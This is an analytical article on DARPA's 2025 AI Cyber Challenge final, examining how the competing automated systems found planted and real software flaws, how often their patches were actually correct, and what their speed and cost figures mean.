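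Lacrosse had the worst collapse. The machine that assigned work to all the others ran out of memory and could not recover, which crashed the whole system. Separately, Lacrosse's proofs were more than 1,200 inputs that triggered the same flaw.

Some faults in the systems were hard to guard against because they caused no visible crash and so triggered no restart. Atlantis, the winning system, failed on every challenge based on Apache POI, a Java library for Microsoft Office files, while still sending the regular signals that meant it was running. POI had seven planted flaws, a ninth of the total, so Atlantis could have done better. Its redundancy did not prevent the failure but kept it from spreading to other projects.

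42-b3yond-6ug had planned for breakdowns. In the semifinal its system had scored nothing on one or two challenges, because of errors in building the code that the team had never tested for. It therefore chose simple, proven methods for BugBuster and assembled a test set of about 80 known bugs from 40 projects. The practice rounds still turned up one problem after another:

- One set of fuzzers stopped halfway through a round because its collection of inputs had grown so large that compressing it took forever.
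- The component that checked crashes fell behind the fuzzers that produced them.
- The software that passed messages between components crashed under the load.

The team usually restarted its tests when someone added a feature, so BugBuster rarely ran for long without interruption. The organizers settled the rules on duplicate patches late in the preparations, and the team wrote two new components to choose which patches to submit, finishing them very close to the deadline. BugBuster ran throughout the final, but a submission bug cost it most of its patch points. The recap predates the results and does not identify the bug, but it may well have been in one of the rushed components.

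### How far plain fuzzing would have got

Interpreting the count of 54 requires knowing how hard the flaws were to find. Zhang and colleagues tested whether plain parallel fuzzing with shared inputs, the starting point for nearly all the finalists, could find each planted flaw.

| | Planted flaws | Plain fuzzing finds | Only the contest systems found | Neither found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
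| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 34 | 22 | 7 |

Fuzzing did so much better on C partly by design. According to the organizers' notes, the flaws in Wireshark, systemd (which starts and manages services on Linux) and the proxy program shadowsocks-libev, 21 of the 40 C flaws, were mainly there to test patching and the sorting of duplicates. Java is also harder for fuzzers because inputs such as XML documents have to make sense as well as be correctly formatted, many of the Java flaws were endless loops or excessive memory use, and the sample inputs supplied with the projects were poorer.

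The results on the 29 flaws that plain fuzzing misses are therefore the most informative. Together, the systems found 22 of them, or 76%. Six of the seven systems found between 7 and 16 each, so the best system found only a little over half.

Several observations suggest that language models were the reason the systems found flaws that fuzzing misses. Buttercup, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain had few bug-finding tools other than basic fuzzing and language models, and all three found such flaws. Fifteen of the 22 were in delta scans, where the system is given the changed lines and a language model can read them. Atlantis and BugBuster also had directed fuzzers, conventional tools that steer toward chosen code, but these found no delta-scan flaw that the systems without them missed.

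One of the 22 was in Apache Commons Compress, a Java library for archive files. An archive can contain a file whose name includes "../", which means "go up one folder". If a program accepts such a name, an attacker can write files outside the folder where the archive is meant to unpack. The planted code cleaned up names before decoding them instead of after. An attacker could write "../" in the percent codes used in web addresses, such as "%2e%2e%2f", and the decoding step would turn it back into "../" after the cleanup. A fuzzer has to produce this sequence by chance, with no feedback to show that it is getting closer. A model that reads the code can detect that the steps are in the wrong order and write the name directly.

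Zhang and colleagues have a stake in these findings. They include members of three of the competing teams, Team Atlanta, All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse, and staff of Kudu Dynamics, which organized the contest. ARPA-H and a gift from Team Atlanta funded the work. The basic counts would be hard to slant, since they come from the official database and all seven teams were sent draft sections. The interpretations leave more room for bias, but some go against the group's own interests. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the winner's lead to other teams' breakdowns. They also conclude that plain fuzzing and a basic patching agent, combined in a system that kept running, could have finished in the top three.

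That conclusion is plausible. Plain fuzzing finds 34 planted flaws, while four of the seven finalists proved 28 or fewer, even counting real flaws. But the finalists' systems had to run for six days on unfamiliar projects without help, which the fuzzing baseline did not, and the finalists' experience suggests that this was the harder part.

### Flaws lost to small faults

The seven systems together found 54 flaws, including 22 that fuzzing misses. The other 32 were among the 34 that fuzzing can find. No system found the other two of these easy flaws, and individual systems missed many more, usually because of a small mismatch between the project and the system's own tools.

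One planted flaw in systemd made the program free the same piece of memory twice, but the program crashed only the second time an input was run. The organizers ran each submitted input 100 times by default, but some systems ran a promising input only once, saw no crash and threw away a valid proof of vulnerability (PoV).

In shadowsocks-libev, the organizers planted five separate overflows in one long function that reads JSON, a common data format. The resulting crashes differed only in the line number, so systems that grouped crashes by function or by similarity counted them as one flaw. In the video decoder dav1d, a calculation could produce a number too large for its variable, an error that the usual sanitizer for memory errors does not detect. Several teams had included a different sanitizer that does detect it, but only Buttercup handled the flaw correctly.

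Other projects broke the systems' assumptions before the search was fully under way. The image library libavif started its fuzzer in an unusual way. PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, downloaded its own copy of the Java fuzzer Jazzer, replacing the version a system had installed and perhaps modified.

An engineer could fix any of these problems in advance by studying the project, but a cyber reasoning system (CRS) has to handle projects that nobody on its team has studied. Zhang and colleagues point out that no finalist tried using language models for this, for example to notice that a build had gone wrong and repair it.

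### Flaws that nobody found

Two of the seven flaws that neither fuzzing nor any contest system found were in C, both in curl. To reach one of them, the input had to pass through AES encryption and Base64, a way of writing binary data as text. The other required a series of bit-level operations. A model had to work backward from the value the program needed to the bytes that would produce it, and an error at any step made the result wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest checking each step with a conventional tool. This seems feasible because most of the systems already had models write Python programs to build their inputs, and Python has libraries for AES and Base64.

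The systems showed a different weakness on PDFBox, where one harness led to six planted flaws. Four made the program run until it timed out, and two used up its memory. Timeouts look almost identical from the outside, so the systems tended to merge several flaws into one. One timeout was also so easy to trigger that once a fuzzer had found it, the program kept getting stuck there and rarely reached the two memory flaws. A person would temporarily fix that flaw and keep searching, but none of the systems did this, even though they could write patches.

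### Were the planted flaws too simple?

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, examined the flaws planted in his project. In *AIxCC curl details*, he calls them fairly straightforward and not deeply hidden. He suspects that many modern tools could find them and thinks future contests should be harder. He did not look closely at the other projects, whose flaws may have been more difficult.

Curl had six planted flaws. Three were nearly identical. In each, the organizers invented a network protocol and added code for it that wrote to an invalid address. In the fourth, the program copied a line from a web server's reply into a 64-byte space without checking that it would fit. The fifth let outsiders supply the formatting instructions for a debugging message. In the sixth, which was subtler, the code used the current second to look up an entry in a list numbered 0 to 59, so it failed only when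 a leap second made the value 60.

Some of the flaws that looked crudest to Stenberg were among the hardest in the contest to prove. He is right that a programmer who read this code would spot most of the mistakes quickly, but the contest's systems could only score for finding a flaw if they produced an input that triggered it, and that could be much harder. Zhang and colleagues list three invalid-address flaws in curl. Two of them are the flaws behind encryption and bit operations that no system reached.

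He also suspects that the real obstacle was the number of other possible problems that tools report. An AI tool, ZeroPath, had recently given him more than 600 for curl. The systems in the final faced this difficulty too, but a working PoV shows that a reported problem is real.

His criticism is stronger on realism. Zhang and colleagues say a few of the planted flaws, including one in curl, resemble puzzles from hacking contests, with a back door that a programmer could simply delete. *Two-year Recap* describes practice flaws that appeared only if the input contained a word such as "crashycrashy", a kind of mistake few programmers make. The organizers' aims varied from project to project. For POI, AIxCC's *Arch Assembly Full* describes a deliberate mixture of back doors, excessive use of resources and one real old bug that let an archive write files outside its folder.

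Stenberg had heard that the general idea was to reintroduce a project's past flaws, and he does not know why the organizers did not do this for curl. They probably chose not to because of their concern about training data. But a person who has to write dozens of new flaws will tend to repeat himself.

The test conditions also favored the systems. Thirty of the 63 flaws were in delta scans, where the systems had only a short change to search, and every scored challenge came with harnesses. The 86% detection rate is therefore a poor guide to how many unknown flaws such systems would find in a large program that nobody had prepared for them.

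### The real flaws

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted, and these are immune to the complaint about realism. The published counts have risen over time:

| Source | Real flaws in the final | Details |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA, August 2025 | 18 | 6 in C and 12 in Java; 11 patched |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 25 | 10 in C and 15 in Java, in ten projects; 12 patched |
| Woeste, later account | 27 | Outside engineers reproduced all of them |

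The earliest figure was provisional, and Carney noted in the slides that more information would follow once the organizers had finished reporting the flaws to the software's maintainers. The count probably grew as people sorted through the crashes and separated those with different causes. The last figure comes from *Hack to the Future*, in which Woeste describes how the security company Ada Logics reproduced 27 issues over several rounds of testing. She works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which brought in Ada Logics. She counts reproducible issues, while Zhang and colleagues count distinct vulnerabilities, which may be why their totals differ slightly. All the figures cover only the final. The semifinal systems had found one real bug, in the database program SQLite.

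DARPA reported that every finalist found at least one real flaw. It counted 11 patches, all for Java, including three from systems that had no PoV for the flaw. One of the six C flaws was in systemd, whose maintainers independently found and fixed it at about the same time.

Not all the real flaws were serious. Most of the Java flaws in Zhang and colleagues' list made a program run out of memory or nest its function calls too deeply, so an attacker could probably crash the program but not take it over. Four of the ten C flaws were calculations whose result was too large for the variable. A few flaws on the list were more dangerous, such as writing or reading past the end of a block of memory in curl and Wireshark.

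Some of the 27 were not security flaws by the maintainers' standards. POI's documentation tells users to expect any type of exception when they process a document, so an input that only causes an exception is not a security bug. Google's OSS-Fuzz service had already found another of the 27, although the project had not yet fixed it. Maintainers had fixed others before Ada Logics got to them, probably because the teams had shared the contest's harnesses and ordinary fuzzing then found the same bugs. The number of previously unknown security flaws was therefore lower than 27, though Woeste does not say by how much.

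## How many of the patches really fixed the flaw?

There is no exact count. In the 2025 final, 43 planted flaws counted as patched because at least one patch for each passed the organizers' tests. Those tests were stricter than usual but could not detect every bad repair. People later reviewed AI-written patches for the same flaws by hand and found that between a fifth and nearly half of those that had passed automatic tests were wrong.

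### How a patch can stop a crash and leave the flaw

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. Mruby's compiler translates a Ruby program into simple instructions, which a virtual machine carries out. If a call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into a list for the virtual machine to unpack. In one case the compiler used the wrong threshold and did not pack 15 arguments. The virtual machine then treated an ordinary value as the address of a list and read memory that it should not have.

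The developers corrected the threshold. An AI agent instead added a check at the point of the crash, so that the virtual machine unpacked the value only if it was a list. This stopped the reported crash, but the compiler bug remained. A similar call on an array, which used a different routine, still read the wrong memory. If the first argument was a list, it passed the check, and the program treated it as the full set of arguments and gave a wrong answer without crashing.

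Rerunning the original proof of vulnerability (PoV) would not reveal either problem. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) notes the same limitation in existing test suites and in fuzzing for variants of a crash. A patch can pass all of these checks while the flaw remains reachable by another path.

Agents tend to patch the code near where the program crashed. On an older set of 300 known flaws, Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, changed a function named in the crash report in 81% of its patches. Developers had fixed 92 of those flaws outside the functions named in the report, but 64% of Codex's patches for these 92 still changed one of the named functions.

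### How the organizers tested patches

The organizers tested each patch on its own. The patch first had to build and pass the functional tests. According to DARPA's guide, these could include the project's public tests and others that the organizers had written, and a system could not always run them itself. After the deadline, the organizers ran the patched program on every known PoV for the flaw, from all the teams and the organizers. If any PoV still crashed the program, the patch had not fixed that flaw.

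This last step made the test unusually strict. In an example in the guide, three teams and the organizers have between them five PoVs for one flaw. One team found only one of the five, but its patch must stop them all. A system's own PoV is a weak test because the system wrote the patch to stop that input. It had no access to its rivals' inputs, which may reach the flaw by other paths.

The rule also gave teams credit for fixing flaws they had not proved. Three systems did this with the five similar overflows in shadowsocks-libev. According to Zhang and colleagues, some systems recognized the pattern and fixed all five in one patch.

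The test was stricter for flaws with more PoVs. Every planted flaw had at least the organizers' own PoV. A real flaw that only one team had found might have a single PoV, in which case that team's patch was tested only on an input the team already had. This may be true of some of the 12 real flaws that were patched.

Even five PoVs are a limited test, because they were written to crash the unpatched program. An attacker who has the patch can see what it blocks and look for a way around it. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 101 known flaws in C, C++ and Java projects. One agent wrote a PoV, a second wrote a patch that stopped it, and the first then attacked the patched program. In 41 of the 101 runs, the first agent found another input that exploited the same weakness. When the second agent repaired the patch, the first got through again in 37% of those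 cases.

The experiment used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, for both roles. With three other models the rate ranged from 31% to 47%. Some of the new attacks may have been slight variations of the old one, because the system rejected only exact repeats. But the attacker had a limited number of attempts, and might have broken more patches if allowed more. None of these patches had faced PoVs from several independent teams, so the contest's patches might have held up better.

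### Two agents in the laboratory

Zhang and colleagues measured how often a patch passes automatic tests but is still wrong. They gave two patching agents all 63 planted flaws, with a working PoV and a crash report for each, so the agents did not have to find the flaws themselves. The agents were Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, a simple agent from Atlantis that searches the code and writes a fix. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose training data ended before the final.

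Each agent had three runs per flaw and could write up to three patches per run. A patch passed if the program built, the PoV no longer crashed it, and the functional tests succeeded. Two experts then judged whether the passing patches were correct.

| Agent | Flaws with a passing patch | Semantically incorrect | Correctly fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRetrieval | 57 of 63 | 26 (46%) | 31 |
| Claude Code | 53 of 63 | 20 (38%) | 33 |

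The automatic tests alone would have made MultiRetrieval look like the better agent, with 90% of the flaws fixed, but it actually fixed 49%. These figures combine the three runs, so both would probably be lower for a single run.

The experts found several kinds of mistakes. In some patches, the agents misjudged the cause. For flaws that made PDFBox loop forever, they often capped the number of repetitions without fixing the error that caused the endless loop. Other patches were incomplete. In libexif, which reads the information that cameras store in photos, a memory function left a pointer to memory that was no longer valid. The agents fixed the code that called the function in the reported crash instead of the function itself, so the problem could still occur when other code called it.

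A patch for the image library libavif stopped the crash but mishandled neighboring pixels when converting colors, so the colors at the edges came out wrong. A bug in systemd freed the same memory twice. An agent's patch deleted a call that freed it, which introduced a memory leak.

Together, the contest systems patched 16 flaws that the two laboratory agents had failed to fix, including the ones in libexif and systemd. They also failed on nine that the agents could fix, often for practical reasons. For example, Atlantis allowed 30 minutes per flaw, and in one case building Wireshark used up most of that time.

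Both the contest systems and the laboratory agents failed to fix seven Java flaws. Four were endless loops, and another was a text-matching pattern that takes extremely long to run on certain inputs. Most patching systems rely heavily on the crash report, which gives little evidence of where the mistake is when a program runs out of time. In mruby, the report led the agent to the wrong place, but without a useful report the systems often had no good place to start.

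### What the finalists' accuracy figures measure

The contest's own figures look better for some teams and much worse for others:

| System | Patches counted | Accurate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis (Team Atlanta) | 37 | 31 | 83.8% |
| Buttercup (Trail of Bits) | 24 | 19 | 79.2% |
| RoboDuck (Theori) | 63 | 20 | 31.7% |
| FuzzingBrain (All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain) | 60 | 14 | 23.3% |
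| Artiphishell (Shellphish) | 11 | 11 | 100% |
| BugBuster (42-b3yond-6ug) | 4 | 3 | 75.0% |
| Lacrosse (Lacrosse) | 3 | 1 | 33.3% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude from these figures that the more accurate finalists got 16% to 21% of their patches semantically wrong, well below the laboratory agents' 38% to 46%. However, the two ranges measure different things.

The contest counted a patch as inaccurate if it failed to build, if it fixed no known flaw, or if the organizers did not select it for scoring. The last group includes redundant patches, which may correctly repair a flaw the team had already fixed. Zhang and colleagues describe their counts as excluding duplicates, but DARPA's guide excludes only duplicate PoVs. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that weak removal of duplicates caused the bursts of invalid patches from FuzzingBrain and RoboDuck. The counts therefore almost certainly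 include redundant patches, which make the finalists' repairs look worse than they were.

Other differences make the finalists look better. The laboratory figures include as wrong any patch that passed every test but changed what the program does. In the contest, such a patch normally counted as accurate, though DARPA planned some further review after the round. The six Atlantis patches that the contest rejected may all have been redundant, and some of the 31 it accepted may be wrong, so Atlantis's actual share of bad repairs could be higher or lower than 16%.

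Artiphishell got all 11 of its patches right, but this is also weak evidence of reliability, because a system whose patches are right 80% of the time would still get 11 in a row right about 9% of the time. Still, Artiphishell fuzzed each patched program, which probably helped.

Still, the bundle results are good evidence that patches were the weak point in the final. The teams submitted 99 bundles linking their findings, and eight were wrong. Seven of those were wrong because the patch failed, and one because it linked items that did not belong together.

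### Newer agents on the same flaws

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeats the laboratory experiment with newer tools. The team ran ten combinations of agent and model from February 2026 on the same 63 flaws and reviewed all 630 patches by hand. The best combinations fixed about 45 flaws (71%), and about 20% of their passing patches were wrong. The weakest fixed about 36, and about 40% of their passing patches were wrong.

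The study uses Claude Code's 33 correct fixes as its 2025 baseline. That figure combines three runs, while the newer agents had only one, so the real improvement was probably larger than the increase from 33 to 45. The choice of model mattered more than the agent software.

The reviewers found 145 semantically incorrect patches and sorted them by type, with some patches in more than one group. The largest group, with 55 patches, changed or broke something the program was supposed to do. Testing against more PoVs would catch few of these, because a program can do the wrong thing without crashing. In the other groups, 38 patches treated the symptom rather than the cause, and 28 added a check that was too weak. Cross-team PoVs are more likely to catch patches in those two groups.

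Some mistakes came from trusting the wrong things. In one Wireshark challenge, many agents sized a memory operation using the length reported in the network packet, which an attacker controls. In a challenge based on Log4j, a Java logging library, many agents limited a dangerous lookup feature to certain protocols, when the correct fix was to disable it completely.

Team Atlanta also tested a remedy in which several agents wrote patches for the same flaw and a model chose the one most likely to be correct. The model was told only that all the patches had passed the tests. The chosen patches were as good as or better than those of the best single agent, and three candidates were enough for most of the gain. Atlantis could not benefit from this in the final because it submitted the first patch that passed.

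### Stricter tests on other flaws

Shen and colleagues tested 11 agents, including the contest's top three systems, on 213 flaws in C and C++ projects. They chose flaws whose proper fix lies outside the functions named in the crash report. They moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code, because about a quarter of agents' patches on the older benchmark had closely resembled the developers' published fixes.

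To pass, a patched program had to survive a set of new crashing inputs, produce the same output as a correctly repaired program on harmless inputs, and pass the project's own tests. On average, the agents' patches stopped the original crash for 83.1% of the flaws but passed every check for only 45.3%. The table gives results for the three contest systems and two general-purpose agents. The last column is calculated from the other two.

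| System | Stopped the original crash | Passed every check | Share of crash-stopping patches that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 48.4% | 47% |
| Buttercup | 72.3% | 42.7% | 41% |
| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 29.6% | 36% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 59.2% | 39% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 56.8% | 42% |

This comparison is fairer than the contest's accuracy figures because every patch faced the same checks. Among patches that stopped the crash, those from the contest systems failed about as often as those from the general-purpose agents. RoboDuck had the lowest failure rate of the five, although its accuracy in the contest was among the worst. This fits the idea that duplicates caused much of its inaccuracy in the contest. But RoboDuck also sometimes produces no patch when its model's confidence is low, so the patches it did produce may have been for easier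 flaws.

In one of the more drastic failures, Buttercup stopped an overflow in the network tool nDPI by deleting the entire block of code that extracted information about encrypted connections. Failures more often came from a narrow check near the crash, as in 41 of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the original crash but failed a later test. Raising Codex's spending limit from $5 to $25 per flaw increased its success rate only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

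The 45.3% is too pessimistic for flaws in general, because the researchers selected hard cases. In the older benchmark, only 92 of the 300 flaws had their fix outside the reported functions. Such flaws were harder for another patching system, *Prism* (2026), which fixed 13 of 21 from the AI Cyber Challenge (62%), compared with 64 of the other 71 (90%).

In a manual review, about 7% of the Atlantis and Codex patches that had passed every check, including the stricter ones, still left the cause of the flaw partly unfixed.

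### Deciding what counts as correct

Tests written by a project's own developers are another way to check a patch. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) collected 112 real bugs and the tests that developers added when fixing them. Xing was on the team behind BugBuster.

One of the bugs was in PHP's range function, which crashed when given a number and an empty list. One possible patch checks both values and reports an error if either is not text. It stops the crash and passes PHP's older tests, but it rejects a number paired with a digit in quotation marks, which PHP is supposed to accept. The developers' new test checks this case.

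Le and colleagues found that few AI patches pass developers' tests and that newer models do only slightly better. This seems to conflict with the large improvement that Team Atlanta measured, but the two studies used different bugs. A developer's test may also reject a sound patch that handles an unusual input differently from the official fix, whereas a reviewer can accept either solution.

But reviewers cannot always tell whether a patch is correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) discusses a study of 877 AI patches for ordinary bugs, all of which had passed their original tests. Running all the developers' tests showed that 68 were wrong. Automatically generated tests showed that 260 differed suspiciously from the official fix, and the developers' tests had missed most of these. People examined 77 of the suspicious patches and judged 22 wrong and four right, but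 could not decide about the other 51. Team Atlanta's reviewers disagreed about only four patches, perhaps because planted flaws have a clearer intended fix.

Human developers also leave gaps. Iranmanesh and colleagues studied 101 official fixes and found that 40 left at least one way to attack the program. In 2016, the developers of plexus-utils, a Java library, tried to stop archives from writing files outside a chosen folder. Their patch checked only that each file's path began with the folder's path. If the folder was called "target", a file in a neighboring folder called "target_EVIL" passed the check. The developers closed this gap more than nine years later.

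After several rounds of attack and repair, the AI patches in that study blocked an average of 62% of the attacks that the official fixes missed, but they let through about 15% of the attacks that the official fixes stopped.

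## How fast and how cheaply did the systems work?

DARPA reported that teams in the 2025 final took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch and that a successful task cost about $152. The 45 minutes probably runs from the discovery of a flaw to the submission of a patch, so it would exclude the time spent searching. Every finalist spent far more than $152 per repaired flaw. The lowest spending was about $1,600 for each patch that the organizers accepted.

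### When the 45 minutes starts

DARPA announced that teams "submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes" but did not say when the timing began. Carney's award slides list 45 minutes as the average time to patch. In DARPA's podcast episode *AIxCC* (2025), Kathleen Fisher, who directed the office behind the contest, said it took 45 minutes "to find, to patch a vulnerability", which could mean finding and patching together or patching alone.

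A patch's score shows when it arrived, because its value fell steadily from 6 points at the start of a task to 3 at the deadline. Before accuracy penalties, the seven systems earned 534 points for 99 accepted patches. That is an average of 5.4 points, the score for a patch that arrives after 20% of the time allowed, which is 72 minutes into a six-hour delta scan or almost two and a half hours into a 12-hour full scan. Accepted patches therefore took at least 72 minutes on average.

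The 45 minutes therefore can't be the mean time from the start of a task to an accepted patch. The most likely explanation is that DARPA counted from discovery, but this is an inference. DARPA may also have used a median, or timed each system's first attempt at a patch rather than the one that scored. Including rejected patches would not easily explain the gap. To bring the mean down to 45 minutes, the 103 rejected patches in Zhang and colleagues' counts would have had to arrive within about 19 minutes on average, and most came from RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain, which both held back unproven patches for at least 45 minutes.

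The same arithmetic gives a rough pace for each system:

| System | Share of time used, average scoring PoV | Share of time used, average accepted patch |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 15% | 16% |
| Buttercup | 13% | 22% |
| RoboDuck | 29% | 16% |
| FuzzingBrain | 4% | 15% |
| Artiphishell | 29% | 35% |
| BugBuster | 28% | 42% (three patches) |
| Lacrosse | 32% (one PoV) | 19% (one patch) |

If a system sent several proofs of vulnerability (PoVs) for one flaw, only the last one scored. The first column therefore makes some systems look slower at finding flaws than they were, and subtracting it from the patch column does not give the time from discovery to patch. Sending several PoVs did not affect the patch column, and Artiphishell's late patches fit its policy of waiting at least an hour before submitting.

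FuzzingBrain was the fastest at proving flaws. Its scoring PoVs arrived on average 15 minutes into a delta scan and 31 minutes into a full scan. Its team's website advertises consistent results in under five minutes, which is faster than either average.

### The fastest scores

FuzzingBrain scored within five minutes on several challenges, and Trail of Bits reports that Buttercup also scored less than five minutes into a task. Scoring that fast is possible only on projects that compile quickly, and Zhang and colleagues measured build times from 16 seconds to more than eight minutes.

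Two other figures in DARPA's announcement measure scale more than speed. Three teams each scored on three different tasks within one minute, which shows that their systems could work on several tasks at once. The systems also analyzed 54 million lines of code. But the 24 projects in the scored challenges contain fewer than 10 million lines, so DARPA probably counted a project again for every challenge based on it (Wireshark had seven).

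Much of the systems' speed came from hardware. Kim and colleagues planned for Atlantis to use about 3,000 processor cores on each delta scan and 1,500 on each full scan. In six hours, 3,000 cores do as much computing as one core does in two years. Atlantis also needed to send language models more text per minute than Anthropic's standard limits allowed, so the organizers negotiated limits more than four times as high.

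Larger budgets probably explain part of the improvement since the 2024 semifinal, where the average time to patch was two hours, according to Carney's slides. According to Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025), a semifinal system had four hours and $100 of model use for each challenge. The final's budget worked out to about $1,000 per challenge.

An average time to patch also leaves out the flaws that a system failed to patch. Each of the seven systems could have patched each of the 63 planted flaws, for a total of 441 opportunities. They produced 99 accepted patches, some of them for real flaws rather than planted ones, so the average covers at most 22% of the cases, presumably the easier ones.

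### Minutes from release to repair in 2016

The 2016 machines also deployed their patches, which the 2025 systems never did. Each round lasted 5.75 minutes. A machine that submitted a proof of vulnerability in a program's first round could attack with it in the second, less than six minutes after the program appeared. A replacement binary submitted in the first round went live at the start of the third, after 11.5 minutes. Mechanical Phish usually submitted its patch in the second round, so the patch took effect about 17 minutes after the program's release.

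These times follow from the rules and one team's policy, and are not averages. They are consistent with Davidson's report that machines patched some rebuilt historical flaws in under five minutes. The official data also allow a rough estimate of how quickly attacks succeeded. The 20 exploited programs were under successful attack for about 13 rounds each, and programs stayed in play for about 17 rounds on average. If the exploited programs stayed in play as long as the others, the first successful attack came after at most four or five rounds, or about 25 minutes.

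The 2016 machines analyzed much smaller programs than the 2025 systems did. They could harden a program without finding its flaw, and nobody had to approve the new version.

### Which part of the delay got shorter

Outside a contest, most of the delay comes after someone has found the flaw. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *AIxCC 2025*, organizations take a median of 35 days to fix a critical flaw in a web application and about 61 days to fix one on an internet-facing computer. The average for all flaws is 252 days. Attackers take an average of about five days to exploit a flaw, presumably from its disclosure.

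Engineering work accounts for only part of the 35 days. Semiconductor Engineering puts it at 6 to 40 hours per flaw, or between one working day and one working week. If a machine did that work instantly, the total would fall to between 28 and 34 days, and attackers would still have more than three weeks. This calculation is rough because the hours and the days may come from different surveys, but the gap is so large that better data is unlikely to close it.

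The remaining weeks go to tasks such as reviewing the patch, testing it on the organization's own equipment and scheduling downtime. Cybersecurity Dive reports that critical infrastructure operators often run customized hardware and software, on which they struggle to test patches or cannot install them at all. It suggests that the contest systems' ability to check their own patches may prove more valuable than their ability to find flaws. However, the systems checked patches by running test inputs and a project's own tests. DARPA's guide limited the contest to x86-64, the processor type in ordinary PCs and servers, so a patch that passed there may still fail on a specialized industrial controller.

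Automation can save far more time when it catches a flaw before release. If a system finds a flaw during a six-hour delta scan, the developers can correct the proposed change before any user installs it, so they don't have to distribute a patch or race attackers. A faster search would also help with old flaws such as Heartbleed, which went unnoticed for more than two years. The final did not measure how much sooner a system would find such flaws, because most of the flaws it used were new and the organizers knew where they were.

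### What the $152 counts

DARPA's announcement gives the cost as $152 "per competition task", which Carney's slides define as the cost per successful PoV, patch, verdict on a static-analysis report, or bundle. The cost per challenge was higher. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or more than $1,000 per system for each of the 48 scored challenges.

Even with this definition, the numbers are inconsistent. Dividing $359,000 by $152 gives about 2,360 successes, but Zhang and colleagues list only about 590 counted submissions, of which about 430 were correct. Dividing $359,000 by 430 gives about $830 per correct submission.

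One possible explanation is that DARPA included duplicates. Lacrosse sent more than 1,200 PoVs for a single flaw, and these alone could make up half of the 2,360. Without them, the cost per success would be about $310. DARPA may instead have divided only the $82,000 spent on language models. That would give about 540 successes, which is between the number of correct submissions and the number of counted ones. Both explanations are inferences from the totals, and the second fits less well with the word "success".

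Even with a correct count, the cost per success would still understate the cost of a repair, because a system that proved a flaw, patched it and linked the proof to the patch had three successes for one repaired flaw. At $830 per success, that repair would cost about $2,500.

DARPA compared the $152 with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But a bounty pays for a flaw in software that people actually use, often one that is hard to find, while the $152 could pay for a correct verdict on someone else's report.

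### What each team spent

The table shows Zhang and colleagues' spending figures and the cost per accepted patch calculated from them. The spending figures add up to about $3,500 less than DARPA's total, mainly because DARPA's figure for language models is higher.

| System | Language models | Cloud computing | Total | Points per $1,000 | Total per accepted patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | $29,400 | $73,900 | $103,300 | 3.80 | $3,300 |
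| Buttercup | $21,100 | $18,500 | $39,600 | 5.54 | $2,100 |
| RoboDuck | $11,500 | $20,300 | $31,800 | 6.63 | $1,600 |
| FuzzingBrain | $12,200 | $63,200 | $75,400 | 2.04 | $5,400 |
| Artiphishell | $2,900 | $54,900 | $57,800 | 2.35 | $5,300 |
| BugBuster | $1,100 | $38,700 | $39,800 | 2.64 | $13,300 |
| Lacrosse | $600 | $7,100 | $7,800 | 1.25 | $7,800 |

Dividing the pooled $359,000 by the 43 planted flaws that the systems patched gives about $8,300 per flaw. This overstates the cost of a repair because seven systems searched the same code, and the total often counts several systems' spending on the same flaw. Running several systems still helped, because together they patched more flaws than any one did alone. Atlantis, the most successful, had only 31 patches accepted.

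RoboDuck and Buttercup earned the most points per dollar, but this is weak evidence that their designs were more economical. Both faded partway through the final, which probably reduced their spending as well as their scores. Atlantis spent $63,700 more than Buttercup and scored 173 more points, or about $370 per extra point, compared with Buttercup's average of $181 per point. Some of Atlantis's extra points came from staying in operation after Buttercup had faded, so the comparison is a poor guide to what Buttercup would have scored with more money. BugBuster's cost per patch was high mostly because of its submission bug.

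The contest also gave teams little reason to economize, because unspent money earned no points. However, a team that overspent either budget would have scored nothing for later submissions. Together the teams spent 38% of the $945,000 available.

Higher-ranked systems spent more on language models, with only RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain out of order. Trail of Bits concludes that the models were worth the money. That may well be true, but a system that keeps running also has more time to spend money and score points. Artiphishell spent little partly because its budget was set incorrectly.

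Request counts are a misleading guide to spending on models. Team Atlanta's *Atlantis Infrastructure* notes that the organizers ranked each team's favorite models by number of requests. By that measure, Atlantis mainly used OpenAI's models, but about two-thirds of its model spending went to Anthropic. Across all seven teams, a request cost about four cents on average.

### Cheap patches and expensive checks

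None of these figures includes the cost of building the systems. Trail of Bits says each finalist received $2 million to prepare for the final. Each also had a cloud budget for development and $150,000 of credits from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Kim and colleagues. The systems are now open source, so a maintainer can use one without paying for its development again, but would have to pay to run it and adapt it to a new project.

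Semiconductor Engineering estimates that an engineer's labor to repair a flaw costs hundreds or thousands of dollars. The leading systems cost $1,600 to $3,300 per accepted patch, which is in the same range, so the final does not show that they were much cheaper than people. However, the systems' figure also includes the cost of finding the flaw.

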